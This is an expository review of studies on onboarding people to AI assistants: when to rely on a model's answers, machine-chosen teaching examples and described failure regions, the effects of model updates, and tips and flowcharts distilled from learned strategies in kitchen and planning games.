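They also recruited 60 people and gave some of them three patterns to use while they judged 14 texts. With the patterns, accuracy was 7.44 percent higher on hotel reviews and 14.19 percent higher at telling whether a person or an AI had written a story. Three patterns fit within working memory, unlike the six guidelines that students had struggled to remember in 2020. But the study did not compare the new patterns with the old guidelines, so the shorter list may explain some of the benefit. The patterns also came from labelled reviews,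 not from a classifier's weights, so people who learned them would know more about fake reviews but not about how any particular classifier works.

A pattern can be real and still be useless to a reader. The system in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) generates patterns and tests them statistically, and it found two to four times as many significant ones as other methods. One of these patterns is that technical terms and political words occur within ten words of each other more often in stories by people than in stories by AI. A person could hardly keep track of this while reading, though a program can count it easily.

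Language models are also poor judges of what people will learn from. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, used them to write lessons on finding a fault in an electrical circuit. A program had first learned the strategy, which is to choose the test that splits the possible fault locations most evenly. If a fraction $p$ of the locations falls on the smaller side, the test provides

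$$-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. With eight possible locations, a four-four split provides 1 bit and a one-seven split provides 0.54.

In an exploratory trial, one group of people studied lessons written by language models, another studied short lessons written by experts, and a third practised without any explanation. All three groups then chose tests for circuits, water pipes and searches through ordered lists. The language models' lessons gave no advantage over practice alone. The expert lessons helped only the people who had started out stronger.

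Other language models had rated the machine-written lessons highly. They also rated machine-written explanations above simple hand-made ones that had helped people learn in earlier studies, judging that the hand-made ones lacked context and depth. Ai and colleagues suspect that a long lesson can take more effort than solving the problem without it. Before the trial, they also checked the top-rated lessons by hand and found that, for one of the three tasks, several ignored the structure of the circuit and would have taught people the wrong strategy.

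## Teaching people when to rely on a model

Onboarding has to teach reviewers who see a model's answers while they work where the model is better or worse than they are, because they cannot tell when to follow it from its accuracy alone. If a model is right on 70 percent of one kind of case, a reviewer who would be right on 60 percent of those cases should follow it, but one who would be right on 90 percent should not.

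### What pathologists wanted to know

In *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for a single prediction, the pathologists wanted to know the model's general strengths and weaknesses, its medical point of view and what its designers had optimised it to do. They compared this to what they know about a colleague they ask for a second opinion. For example, a doctor who knows that a colleague tends to grade cancers severely can allow for it.

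Developers cannot answer such general questions with heatmaps and highlighted words, so they have to find another way. In *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021) describe how hard this was when they were preparing a slide deck for pathologists who would use an AI assistant to grade prostate biopsies. Accuracy figures did not help the pathologists much, because they didn't know how often they themselves made mistakes on the same kinds of case.

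The engineers compared the model with general pathologists, grade by grade. The model was notably better at telling grade group 1, the least severe, from grade group 2. The slide deck therefore advised pathologists who were unsure between the two groups to consider the model's answer carefully when it predicted group 1, because they might otherwise grade the cancer too severely.

Writing the deck also led the team to change the model. Pathologists minded missed tumours more than false alarms, because they could check a false alarm but might never look again at a tumour the assistant had missed, so the engineers adjusted the model to miss fewer tumours. Pathologists also asked how well the model handled difficult material such as crushed tissue, and the team couldn't answer until it had labelled those cases.

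Twenty pathologists then used the assistant in an eight-week study and got a short reminder of the slides each week. Nine of the 17 who completed a survey afterwards mentioned the advice about groups 1 and 2.

| Accuracy | Recalled the advice | Did not recall it |
|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 71% | 69% |
| With the assistant | 78% | 72% |

The difference was statistically significant with the assistant but not without it. This is consistent with the advice having helped, but everyone had seen the slides, so the study had no untaught group. Cai and colleagues also made the comparison only after seeing the survey answers, and the nine may just have paid more attention to the assistant.

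Researchers have learned less about other health professions. Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) interviewed 12 health professionals and four students for *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI* because, they write, it is still unclear how to introduce AI to users without a technical background.

### Modelling habits and memories

The advice about grade groups came from engineers who studied one model by hand. In 2021, Mozannar and colleagues developed a method that automatically chooses what to teach. It assumes that people start with a habit, such as using the model's answer only when they feel unsure. A worked example replaces the habit for any later case that seems similar enough. The model of a person is

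$$r(z) = \begin{cases} \text{vote of the similar examples} & \text{if } K(z, z_i) > \gamma_i \text{ for some example } i \\ g_0(z) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $r(z) = 1$ means the person uses the model's answer on case $z$, and $r(z) = 0$ means they give their own answer. $K(z, z_i)$ measures how similar the case is to example $z_i$, $\gamma_i$ is how similar the case has to be before the person applies that example, and $g_0$ is the habit. If several examples apply, each one's vote counts in proportion to its similarity. Suppose a question about a film composer has a similarity of 0.8 to a music question that the model got right, and 0.6 to a film question that it got wrong. The person uses the model's answer, because 0.8 is larger than 0.6.

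To choose the examples, the designer needs cases with known answers and an estimate of how often people get each one wrong. The best choice on each case is whichever answer, the person's or the model's, has the lower expected error. At each step, the algorithm adds the example and surrounding region of similar cases that would most reduce the person's errors.

The size of the region matters as much as the example. Suppose people usually ignore the model, and there are 20 music questions, of which the model gets 18 right and people get ten. Teaching people to trust the model on music would prevent eight mistakes. If the lesson also covered ten film questions, of which the model gets two right and people get six, it would add four mistakes, for a net reduction of only four. A lesson that covered a single question could prevent at most one mistake.

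If every case in a region has the same best choice, the reduction in errors has diminishing returns, as coverage does in SP-LIME. The greedy algorithm then comes with a similar guarantee:

$$L_{\text{greedy}} \le \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right) L_{\text{best}} + \tfrac{1}{e}\, L_{\text{habit}}$$

$L_{\text{habit}}$ is the person's error rate before teaching, and $L_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest error rate that the same number of examples could produce. If these are 0.30 and 0.10, the error rate after teaching is at most $0.63 \times 0.10 + 0.37 \times 0.30$, or about 0.17. This bound holds only for people who learn as the formula describes and don't apply an example outside its region.

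Mozannar and colleagues simulated what happens when the designer knows less about the person. The simulated people were more accurate than the AI but used its answers too often. The researchers had them study 30 examples, then measured how far their accuracy fell below that of someone who always made the best choice.

| What the designer knew | Points below the best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| The person's habit and where they make mistakes | 6.4 |
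| Only where they make mistakes | 6.9 |
| Only their habit | 13.5 |
| No teaching | 16.7 |

Knowing the habit hardly mattered, but a lack of information about where people made mistakes lowered the score by about seven points. A designer with a limited budget should therefore spend it on testing people without the model. The pathology team reached a similar conclusion when it found that the model's accuracy meant little to doctors who did not know their own accuracy.

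### Drawing the right lesson from an example

Mozannar and colleagues then tested the method on online workers who answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. The researchers sorted the questions into 11 topics, such as music and football, and simulated an AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. This let them check whether people had understood the AI's weaknesses.

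The workers studied nine examples, each from a different topic. For each one, they answered a question and then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. They then saw two more questions that showed where the region ended, one just inside its edge and one just outside. The best choice was to use the AI on one of these and not on the other. The screen also listed the ten words that LIME weighted most heavily in the region. Finally, the workers wrote a rule in their own words. They could read their rules during the 15-question test.

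A second group studied examples that LIME had selected, without the contrasting questions or the list of words. A third group had no teaching. Each group had 50 people. In the test, the taught groups had to decide, without seeing the AI's answer, whether to let it answer, while the untaught group could see the answer first. The score, out of 100, measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one.

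| | Taught | Taught with LIME's examples | Untaught, could see the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Score when people answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Score when they used the AI's answer | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |

The taught group did as well overall as untaught people who could see the AI's answers, which is mildly encouraging. They were significantly better at picking questions to answer themselves but worse at picking questions to hand over to the AI. The design may partly explain the second result, because untaught people could press the AI's button whenever its answer matched their own. The experiment had no untaught group that could not see the AI's answers, so it cannot show how much the teaching helped.

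The researchers also read the rules that people had written. A correct rule would say that the AI was good, or bad, at a particular topic. Only 25 of the 50 people in the taught group drew the right lessons. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad (such as that the AI was good at questions about people, when it was good at questions about musicians), too narrow, or about the type of question. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant. Of the 50 people who studied LIME's examples, 14 drew the right lessons.

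In the taught group, people who wrote down accurate lessons scored 62.8 overall, and the others scored 53.5. Some of this gap may reflect ability or effort, because the study did not assign people to understand the lessons. Even those with accurate lessons scored only 53.4 when they used the AI's answer, evidently because they often ignored what they had written. The AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on the rest, so anyone who had followed accurate rules on the nine topics they covered would have scored close to 100.

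The test may have underestimated the method, because Mozannar and colleagues chose the nine examples without data on where the workers made mistakes, which was the information that mattered most in the simulation. But the AI's strengths and weaknesses were also unusually easy to learn. Real models are seldom perfect on one topic and very poor on another, and when the researchers examined a leading model for these questions, they found only a few small regions where it did badly.

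### Finding regions and putting them into words

Half of the learners had failed to put the lesson into words, so in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar, Lee and colleagues had a language model do it for them. Their method, IntegrAI, begins with recordings of people doing a task alone and with the AI. The recordings show where people make mistakes and when they use the AI's answer.

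IntegrAI turns each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images or texts close together. A region is everything within some distance $\gamma$ of a centre $c$:

$$\lVert w \circ (e - c) \rVert < \gamma$$

Here $e$ is the embedding together with the AI's answer, and the weights $w$ stretch or shrink each dimension, so that a region can ignore differences that don't matter. Every region has one recommendation, either to use the AI's answer or to ignore it. The value of a region $N$ is the number of mistakes that the recommendation would save compared with people's existing habit:

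$$G(N) = \sum_{i \in N} \bigl[\text{loss}_i(\text{habit}) - \text{loss}_i(\text{recommendation})\bigr]$$

Suppose people ignore the AI on 100 photographs taken at night and get 30 wrong, while the AI gets 15 wrong. Teaching them to use the AI there would prevent 15 mistakes. If they already use it there, the lesson would prevent none, however good the AI is. IntegrAI adds regions one at a time, looking each time for the most valuable one, and the designer sets limits on how small, large or mixed a region can be.

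A region is only a set of points, so a language model has to describe it. A description can fit the region and also fit many cases outside it. IntegrAI starts by giving the language model captions of 15 cases from inside the region and five from outside, and the model writes a first description. IntegrAI then uses the embeddings to find two counterexamples: the outside case that best matches the description and the inside case that matches it worst. It gives these to the language model too, which writes a new description.

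In one example, the region contains photographs of highways at night with no cars. The first description mentions a highway at night in clear, rainy or snowy weather, but not the lack of cars, because the captions mention cars only when there are some. The search for counterexamples finds a city street full of cars on a clear night, which is outside the region, and a highway on a clear night, which is inside. The second description contrasts a clear highway with busy city streets. After another round, the language model's final description is driving on "a clear and uncongested highway during the night" in various weather conditions.

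The outside examples can matter a lot in a single case. For photographs that all contained an apple, the method answered "fruit" without outside examples and "apple" with them. Over many objects, however, they raised the similarity between the description and the right word only from 65.1 to 67.0 out of 100, and ten rounds of counterexamples raised it to 68.0. Both gains are smaller than the uncertainty in the figures.

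### Traffic lights

The onboarding starts with a card that lists the AI's inputs and training data, the average accuracy of the AI and of people, and the AI's accuracy on a few kinds of case. The person then takes one lesson for each region. They first try a case from the region, with the AI's answer on the screen, and learn whether they and the AI were right. They then see the region's written description, the recommendation, the accuracy of people and of the AI in that region, and a gallery of similar cases. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

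In the first experiment, online workers decided whether blurred photographs taken from cars showed a traffic light. Mozannar and colleagues used data from 25 earlier participants to find ten regions, then tested four groups of 50 people. Some groups worked under two conditions in random order.

| | Accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | |
| People alone | 78.5% | 5.4 |
| People with the AI | 77.2% | 7.8 |
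| The same, after onboarding | 82.6% | 5.9 |
| After onboarding, with recommendations on screen | 79.9% | 7.6 |
| Recommendations on screen, no onboarding | 81.4% | 8.7 |
| After a simpler onboarding | 80.4% | 6.8 |

Without onboarding, people working with the AI did slightly worse than people alone or the AI alone. Onboarding made them faster and raised their accuracy by 5.4 points (p = 0.042), the only statistically significant improvement among the conditions in the table. Everyone had seen the card, so the gain in accuracy came from the lessons.

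The simpler onboarding used regions from an older method and gave people examples and feedback but no written descriptions. People who took it scored about two points lower than those who took the full version, a gap that could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that lessons can help, but little evidence that IntegrAI's regions and descriptions are the reason they do.

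Showing the recommendations during the task did not make people who had taken the onboarding more accurate. When software checked each image against the regions and displayed the matching advice, they used the AI's answer on 66.5 percent of images, compared with 25.5 percent without the display, and they took longer. Each recommendation covers a whole region and is wrong for some images in it. Someone who has learned the pattern can still look at the image and disagree, but a recommendation on the screen may discourage this.

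### Exam questions

The second experiment used multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a collection covering 57 subjects. The AI was GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model that newer ones have long surpassed. People saw its answer with a one-sentence explanation. The onboarding had seven lessons.

This time, onboarding had no effect. People scored 52.8 percent alone, 75.0 percent with the AI, and 74.4 percent with the AI after onboarding. Showing recommendations on screen without onboarding seemed to lower accuracy to 69.8 percent and add about six seconds per question, though the drop in accuracy was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

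Mozannar and colleagues suggest that people could already learn much of what the lessons taught from the AI's explanations. GPT-3.5 often responded that it couldn't answer, for example because a question did not specify which president. They also point to the 20-point accuracy gap between people and the AI. On a subject where the AI gets half the questions right, someone who would get 52.8 percent right alone gains less than three points by following a lesson's correct warning to ignore the AI. People had more to gain from knowing when to rely on the AI with blurred traffic lights, where they and the AI were about equally accurate but made different mistakes.

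*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* considers other reasons for the failure. The first is that language models may not fail in patterns that anyone could teach. To check, the researchers measured two properties of a group of questions $G$, where $W$ is the set of questions that the model gets wrong and $C$ the set that it gets right:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|G \cap W|}{|W|}, \qquad \text{error ratio} = \frac{|G \cap W|}{|G \cap C|}$$

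Teaching people about a group with low coverage prevents few mistakes, and teaching them about a group with a low error ratio warns them away from answers that are mostly right. The researchers set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, so the model is wrong on at least a third of the group.

The researchers grouped 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each requires. For GPT-3.5-turbo, five groups were above this threshold, and they contained 37.6 percent of its errors. For GPT-4o, a stronger model, only one group was above it, with 11.2 percent of the errors. Both models therefore had teachable patterns, but even a perfect lesson on GPT-4o's only pattern would have warned people of about one in nine of its errors. Grouping the problems differently might reveal more patterns. Still, this kind of onboarding may become less useful as models improve, because their remaining errors could be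 too scattered for a short lesson to cover.

The second possibility is that IntegrAI described the patterns badly. Another language model rated how closely automatic descriptions matched the known groups, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). IntegrAI's descriptions averaged at most 3.25, a level at which they often leave out something important. Giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common usually worked better, with averages of up to about 4.5. The test slightly disadvantages IntegrAI because it is meant to find where people's habits are wrong, not just where the model fails.

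Finally, people might have learned the lessons without getting more questions right, because knowing that a model is probably wrong doesn't give you the answer. The researchers taught IntegrAI's original lessons to 20 people, and asked them before and after the lessons whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions. Afterward, 18 of the 20 people were better at anticipating its failures. On questions about global facts, accuracy at this task rose from 13 to 87 percent.

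The lessons reduced accuracy in some subjects, most of all in moral scenarios, where it fell from 64 to 12 percent, apparently because people applied descriptions to questions that did not fit them. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. They answered the same questions before and after the lessons, and there was no comparison group that went without the lessons. The result is therefore better evidence that people can learn such lessons than of how much a typical user would learn.

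### Describing how a model behaves

IntegrAI's recommendations tell people what to do. Designers can instead tell people how often the model is right on a certain kind of case and leave the decision to them. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) call such statements behaviour descriptions and recommend limiting them to common or serious failures, because people start to ignore constant warnings.

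They tested the idea with 225 online workers on three tasks: spotting fake Chicago hotel reviews, identifying landscapes in satellite images, and identifying bird species. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the answers with descriptions of the AI's behaviour.

The AI was again simulated, and the researchers told people that it was 90 percent accurate. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only two of five cases from one difficult group and one of five from another. In the review task, these groups were reviews of fewer than 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. The description appeared beside each difficult case as real-time assistance, so people had nothing to memorise.

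On the reviews and the birds, people with the descriptions did significantly better than people who worked alone, but not significantly better than people who saw only the AI's answers. On the satellite images, the three groups did not differ significantly. People were already about 90 percent accurate on these images without help, and they could see the AI's mistakes for themselves.

In the review task, most of the gain from the descriptions came from ordinary reviews, on which people followed the AI more. The descriptions did not significantly improve accuracy on the difficult reviews, where the researchers had mainly expected them to help. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that an AI seems more dependable once people know that it fails only in certain cases.

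Surprisingly, people did not do better on the difficult reviews. There are two possible answers, so anyone who learns that the AI is right 20 percent of the time can choose the opposite answer and be right 80 percent of the time. The researchers think people did not know how to use the number. A description such as "the opposite of this answer is usually right" might have worked better, but the researchers did not test one.

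The bird task supports this explanation. The descriptions told people which two species the AI confused, so they also knew which alternative to consider. When the AI confused two kinds of woodpecker, people who saw only its answers did worse than people who worked alone, but people who also saw the description did not.

Cabrera and colleagues argue that fixing a known failure in a model is often slow and expensive, because it may take a lot of new training data, and that the fix can cause other problems. Describing the failure to users can protect them until developers fix the model. But someone has to discover the failure first, and in this experiment the researchers had created the failures themselves.

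### Decisions without a clear right answer

In Community Jameel's *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant*, David Sontag, who worked on both Mozannar studies, imagines that doctors may one day have to complete similar training before using AI to make treatment decisions. Those decisions are very different from the traffic-light task. IntegrAI also needs an agreed true answer, because it decides whether a lesson should recommend the AI by comparing both the AI's answer and the person's answer with the truth.

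Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Training Towards Critical Use* that many real decisions do not meet this condition, because the label a model predicts may not match what the professional is trying to achieve. They give social work, criminal justice and healthcare as examples. A model might predict whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years, while a social worker has to judge whether the child is in danger now. If the prediction and the social worker's judgment differ, the later record of removals does not show which was right.

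A lesson based on those records would teach social workers to predict removals. Training could instead explain what the model predicts and which facts it cannot take into account. The pathologists wanted similar information about their assistant's objective. Social workers could then decide how the prediction bears on their own question. Testing whether such training worked would be harder, because an evaluator could not simply count correct answers.

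### When the model changes

Lessons about a model can also become wrong when its developers update it. Suppose people are taught to ignore a model on a subject where it is right 40 percent of the time and they are right 55 percent of the time. If an update raises the model's accuracy on that subject to 80 percent, people who still ignore it will be 25 percentage points less accurate than if they relied on it. If the model gets worse on a subject where people were taught to trust it, they will accept more mistakes than before.

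A model can get worse at some tasks even when its overall score improves. *Eureka* (2024) found that GPT-4o was much better than earlier versions of GPT-4 at following instructions about punctuation but worse at following instructions about length. On questions from different academic disciplines, gains and losses partly cancelled out, so the average hid large changes in which questions the model got right.

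*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for users' difficulty in understanding how an update has changed a model's reasoning. According to the paper, updates have substantially reduced the joint performance of people and models, which recovered as people adjusted their mental models. Recovery may take longer when people understand less about the change. The problem is worst for users who know the old version well and trust that knowledge. Successful onboarding produces such users, so the people who learned the most from it could be the most affected.

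*Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (2026) notes that an unexpected change in a model could be dangerous for people such as drivers of semi-autonomous cars, and mentions similar concerns about language models. Developers can try to keep a new model compatible with the old one, but most methods use the old model as a reference during training, and companies often restrict access to it. These methods were also designed to keep a model's internal representations compatible, which does not guarantee that the new model will make the same mistakes as the old one.

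Cabrera and colleagues propose rerunning the analysis after each update and giving users new descriptions. This is easiest when the descriptions appear beside each case, because the software can replace them at once, whereas people who have memorised a lesson have to unlearn it first. IntegrAI could in principle help them, since it looks for regions where users' current habits are wrong. After an update, a designer could treat the old lessons as the habit, and the method would find the regions where those lessons now mislead people. Mozannar and colleagues tested only people who were new to a model, so it is unknown whether a short correction would replace what experienced users had learned.

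## Tips and flowcharts drawn from learned strategies

In many jobs, each decision affects the ones after it, unlike in moderating hotel reviews, where misjudging one review does not make the next any harder. A kitchen manager who gives a slow worker a long task cannot use that worker for anything else until it is done, and may never find out whether the choice delayed the meal. Computers can learn good strategies for such tasks by playing through them thousands of times. These strategies are usually too complicated for a person to read, so researchers try to pass on the part that would help people most.

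Researchers call such a strategy a policy. It specifies which action to take in every situation. A reward is the number of points an action earns. In a game where the aim is to finish quickly, the player might lose one point at each time step, so the total reward is minus the number of steps. In reinforcement learning, a program improves its policy by trial and error to maximize its total reward.

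The Q-value of an action, $Q^*(s, a)$, is the total reward a player can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and playing perfectly from then on. If each step has a reward of −1, and the game would take 30 more steps with one move and 34 with another, their Q-values are −30 and −34. The second move is a mistake that adds four steps, even if nothing visibly goes wrong at the time.

### Searching for the most valuable tip

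*Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021) uses Q-values to choose a tip, a single if-then rule that changes one part of how a person acts. A tip only has to correct a serious mistake, whereas a surrogate would summarise the whole learned policy, including what people already do well.

The method relies on a known result about policies. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average total reward of policy $\pi$, and let $\pi^*$ be the best possible policy. Then

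$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_a Q^*(s_t, a) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situation and the action at step $t$ when someone plays by $\pi$. Each term in the sum is the cost of one move compared with the best move available. A player who makes one four-step mistake and two one-step mistakes finishes six steps behind a perfect player.

The algorithm takes recordings of games that people played without help. For each candidate tip $\rho$, it goes through the recordings and replaces the person's action with the tip's action wherever the tip's condition holds. It then picks the tip that gives the highest total:

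$$\text{total}(\rho) = \sum_{\text{games}}\ \sum_{\text{steps}} Q^*\big(s,\ \rho(s, a)\big)$$

Here $\rho(s, a)$ is the tip's action if its condition is true in situation $s$, and the recorded action $a$ otherwise.

Suppose there are recordings of 100 games, and two situations in which people make mistakes. The numbers are made up:

| | Early: server is free, a burger needs cooking | Late: sous-chef is free, a burger needs plating |
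|---|---|---|
| Times it occurs in 100 games | 100 | 200 |
| Best action and its Q-value | Cook: −30 | Plate: −6 |
| Common mistake and its Q-value | Leave the server idle: −34 | Leave the sous-chef idle: −7 |
| Times people make the mistake | 80 | 150 |

The algorithm chooses a tip to have the server cook over a tip to have the sous-chef plate because the cooking tip would save more steps. It would correct 80 mistakes that each waste four steps, saving 320 steps, or 3.2 per game. The plating tip would correct more mistakes, but each wastes only one step, so it would save 1.5 steps per game.

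A simpler method copies the best player's most common moves. Bastani and colleagues built this method for comparison by replacing $Q^*(s, a)$ in the formula with the number of times the best policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$. If the best player meets both situations as often as people do, 100 games contain 100 of the cooking moves and 200 of the plating moves. The cooking tip then adds $80 \times 100 = 8{,}000$ to the score and the plating tip adds $150 \times 200 = 30{,}000$. The simpler method chooses the plating tip because it doesn't account for how much each mistake hurts performance.

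A weakness of the Q-value method is that it uses recordings of people who had no tip and assumes that following one would barely change which situations arise later. In the example, a server who is busy cooking might leave the sous-chef with more plating to do. If the late situation came up four times per game instead of twice, and people still made the mistake three-quarters of the time, they would lose 3 steps instead of 1.5. The cooking tip would then save 1.7 steps per game rather than 3.2. Bastani and colleagues report that the situations did not shift substantially in their data.

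The journal version of the paper, *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), adds that a correct tip can leave people worse off if they follow it perfectly but do not adapt the rest of their play. Classification rules do not have this problem because each case is decided separately.

### The virtual kitchen

To test the method, Bastani and colleagues built a game in which the player manages a kitchen and must serve four burgers as fast as possible. Someone must chop the meat for each burger, then cook it, then plate it. The chef cooks a burger in four steps, the sous-chef in eight and the server in 12. But the server plates one in a single step, while the chef needs six. Players learn these speeds only by assigning tasks, and sometimes they should leave a worker idle until a more suitable task comes up.

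The researchers trained a small neural network to play well and estimated the Q-values of its moves with a random forest. They searched for tips using only recordings of the worst-performing quarter of players. They discarded tips that applied in fewer than 10 percent of situations, because they could not estimate their value reliably. They also discarded tips that the network's play contradicted more than half the time, and merged rules about individual burgers into general ones such as "Server should cook twice". In pilot tests, online workers could not apply combinations of tips.

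In the normal version of the game, people played three rounds with all three workers. In the disrupted version, they played two such rounds and then four more after the chef left. Perfect play takes 20 steps with the chef and 34 without. A first set of players, 183 in the normal version and 172 in the disrupted one, played without tips. The recordings came from their games, and afterwards they picked from a list of 13 or 14 tips the one they thought would most help others.

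New players then received the algorithm's tip, the frequency-copying method's tip, the earlier players' favourite tip or no tip. Of these players, 1,317 played the normal version and 1,011 played the disrupted one.

| Source of the tip | Tip in the normal version | Steps in the last round | Tip after the chef left | Steps in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 23.9 | | 37.8 |
| Algorithm | "Chef should never plate" | 23.0 | "Server should cook twice" | 37.1 |
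| Frequency copying | "Chef should chop once" | 24.0 | "Sous-chef should plate twice" | 38.4 |
| Earlier players | "Strategically leave some workers idle" | 24.1 | "Server should cook once" | 37.6 |

These averages come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 22.5 steps, instead of 23.0, for the algorithm's tip in the normal version.

The algorithm's tip was significantly better than every alternative in both versions. In the last round of the normal version, 35 percent of people given the tip played perfectly, compared with 24 to 29 percent in the other groups. In the disrupted version, after the chef left, 19 percent of people given the tip played perfectly, compared with less than 1 percent in the other groups.

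The average gains were more modest, with the tip closing about a fifth of the gap between untutored and perfect play in both versions. The algorithm had predicted that the tip would save 2.4 steps in one version and 2.3 in the other, but people saved 0.9 and 0.7. Some shortfall was likely, because the predictions assumed that everyone would follow the tip and were based on the weakest players, who had the most to gain.

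The frequency-copying method produced a tip that was correct but made people slower after the chef left. A perfect player does have the sous-chef plate twice, but this happens near the end, when little time is left to save. Cooking is the bottleneck. A designer who just shows people what an expert does most often could draw their attention away from the decisions that matter.

### Tips that people resist

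People followed "Server should cook once" more often than "Server should cook twice", even though only the second is correct. Players were not told who or what had produced a tip, so distrust of algorithms cannot explain the difference. A likelier reason is that the correct tip was further from what players had learned in the first two rounds. The server cooks very slowly, so when the chef was present, they had learned never to let the server cook.

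The earlier players noticed that the server should cook more than before, but the number they chose was one burger too low. Their second most popular choice was that the server should never cook, which people who had only played the normal version also chose when asked to imagine the chef leaving. The group with no tip acted in line with the players' tip about as often as the group that saw it, so the tip mostly recommended what people would have done anyway.

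The share of people who followed the algorithm's tip more than doubled over the four rounds. Several wrote afterwards that they had ignored it at first because it seemed wrong, then tried it and finished sooner. One person used it in two rounds, did badly in both and ignored it in the last round. A tip like this probably needs a trial period, and an employer who measured its effect on the first day would underestimate it. Explaining the tip might also help, for example by saying that the sous-chef cannot cook everything in time, but the researchers did not test this.

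Bastani and colleagues also found that people learned more than the tip. The perfect strategy without the chef requires the sous-chef to plate twice and the server to chop only once. People with the algorithm's tip did both more often than people with no tip, although nobody had shown them either rule. Some of this may follow automatically from the tip, since a server who spends 24 steps cooking has less time to chop and plate. But the tip does not determine the whole strategy, and the 19 percent who played perfectly had to work out the rest.

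The tip stayed on the screen in every round, so the trials don't show whether people would have kept using the strategy without it. The method also needs a good policy to learn from, and the researchers chose a game in which they could work out perfect play. For hospitals or delivery firms, where nobody knows the best strategy, they suggest using the records of the best workers. Tips from those records could spread good habits but wouldn't include anything that was new to everyone.

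### From a learned strategy to a flowchart

In *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021) tried to give people a whole strategy, whereas a tip changes one part of a strategy. They studied how people gather information before choosing, for example when comparing routes for a road trip.

In their game, a monkey climbs a tree along one of six paths. Each path has three steps, and each step leads to a spot with a hidden reward or penalty. The player can look at any of the 12 spots for one dollar each in game money, and then chooses a path. The score is the total along the path minus the fees. A policy for this game determines which spot to look at next, given everything seen so far, and when to stop looking. The researchers counted more than 16 million possible states of knowledge, so nobody could read the best policy as a table.

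Their method, AI-Interpret, starts by running the best policy on 64 games and recording what it looked at. It describes each look with yes-or-no conditions from a vocabulary of about 14,000, such as whether the spot is at the top of the tree. It then trains a decision tree to separate the looks that the policy chose from looks it could have chosen but did not. Every route through the tree that ends in "look" becomes a group of conditions joined by "and", and the groups are joined by "or". In the version of the game where the top of the tree matters most, the formula amounts to

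$$\text{look}(x) = \text{unseen}(x) \wedge \text{top}(x) \wedge \neg\,\text{found}_{48}$$

Someone who follows this formula looks at unseen spots at the top until they find a 48, the highest possible reward. Each of the six top spots has a one-in-four chance of holding a 48, so they look at a little over three on average.

Sometimes no short formula fits all the recordings, because the best policy does odd things in rare situations. AI-Interpret therefore groups similar recorded looks into clusters. If it cannot find an acceptable formula, it drops the cluster that is hardest to describe and tries again. Across 12 test problems, it found an acceptable formula every time. The same search without this step succeeded in 27 percent of runs, and a version that dropped recordings at random succeeded in 38 percent.

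AI-Interpret accepts a formula if it is short enough and earns at least 70 percent of the best policy's reward. This standard differs from fidelity because a formula can disagree with the policy often and still pass, provided the disagreements reduce the reward only slightly. That suits people who want to play well, but not an auditor who wants to know what the policy does in rare situations, because AI-Interpret drops those cases.

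Finally, the researchers translated the conditions into questions by hand and arranged them in a flowchart, which they refined in pilot tests. The player picks a spot, answers the questions and arrives at "Click it" or "Don't click it". The flowchart earns 98 percent as much as the best policy in the version where the top matters most, and 94 percent where the first step matters most. It earns only 75 percent where all three steps matter equally, because the best strategy there is more complicated.

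### Playing with a flowchart

Three experiments, one for each version of the game, compared people who had the flowchart with people who had no help. The analyses covered 157, 146 and 119 people.

| Step with the largest rewards | Looks that matched the flowchart, without it | With it | Median score without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 46.6% | 74.1% | 33.3 | 36.8 |
| First | 44.7% | 65.7% | 22.9 | 24.5 |
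| All equal | 33.5% | 54.0% | 4.0 | 6.2 |

The gains in score were significant in the first and third experiments. In the second, people's habit of checking the nearest rewards first was already a good strategy, so there was little for the flowchart to improve. The third flowchart was the hardest to use. The researchers trained everyone at length and led them through the questions one at a time, and sessions took 51 minutes on average.

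The researchers paid people in the flowchart groups for following the chart and people in the other groups for scoring well. The flowchart groups' closer agreement with the chart therefore partly reflects the payment. Their higher scores are more convincing, because these groups were not paid for scoring well. The scores show that people can carry out a machine's strategy from a flowchart, but not that they would choose to follow it.

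A fourth experiment, with 440 people, compared the flowchart with feedback. After each choice of path, the screen showed whether the first move had been the best one, and mistakes led to a delay. Across the three versions, median scores were 20.1 with flowcharts and 14.3 with feedback. The flowchart was again no better than feedback when the first step mattered most. The feedback covered only people's moves, not which spots they had looked at, so feedback on each look might have brought scores closer to those with the flowchart.

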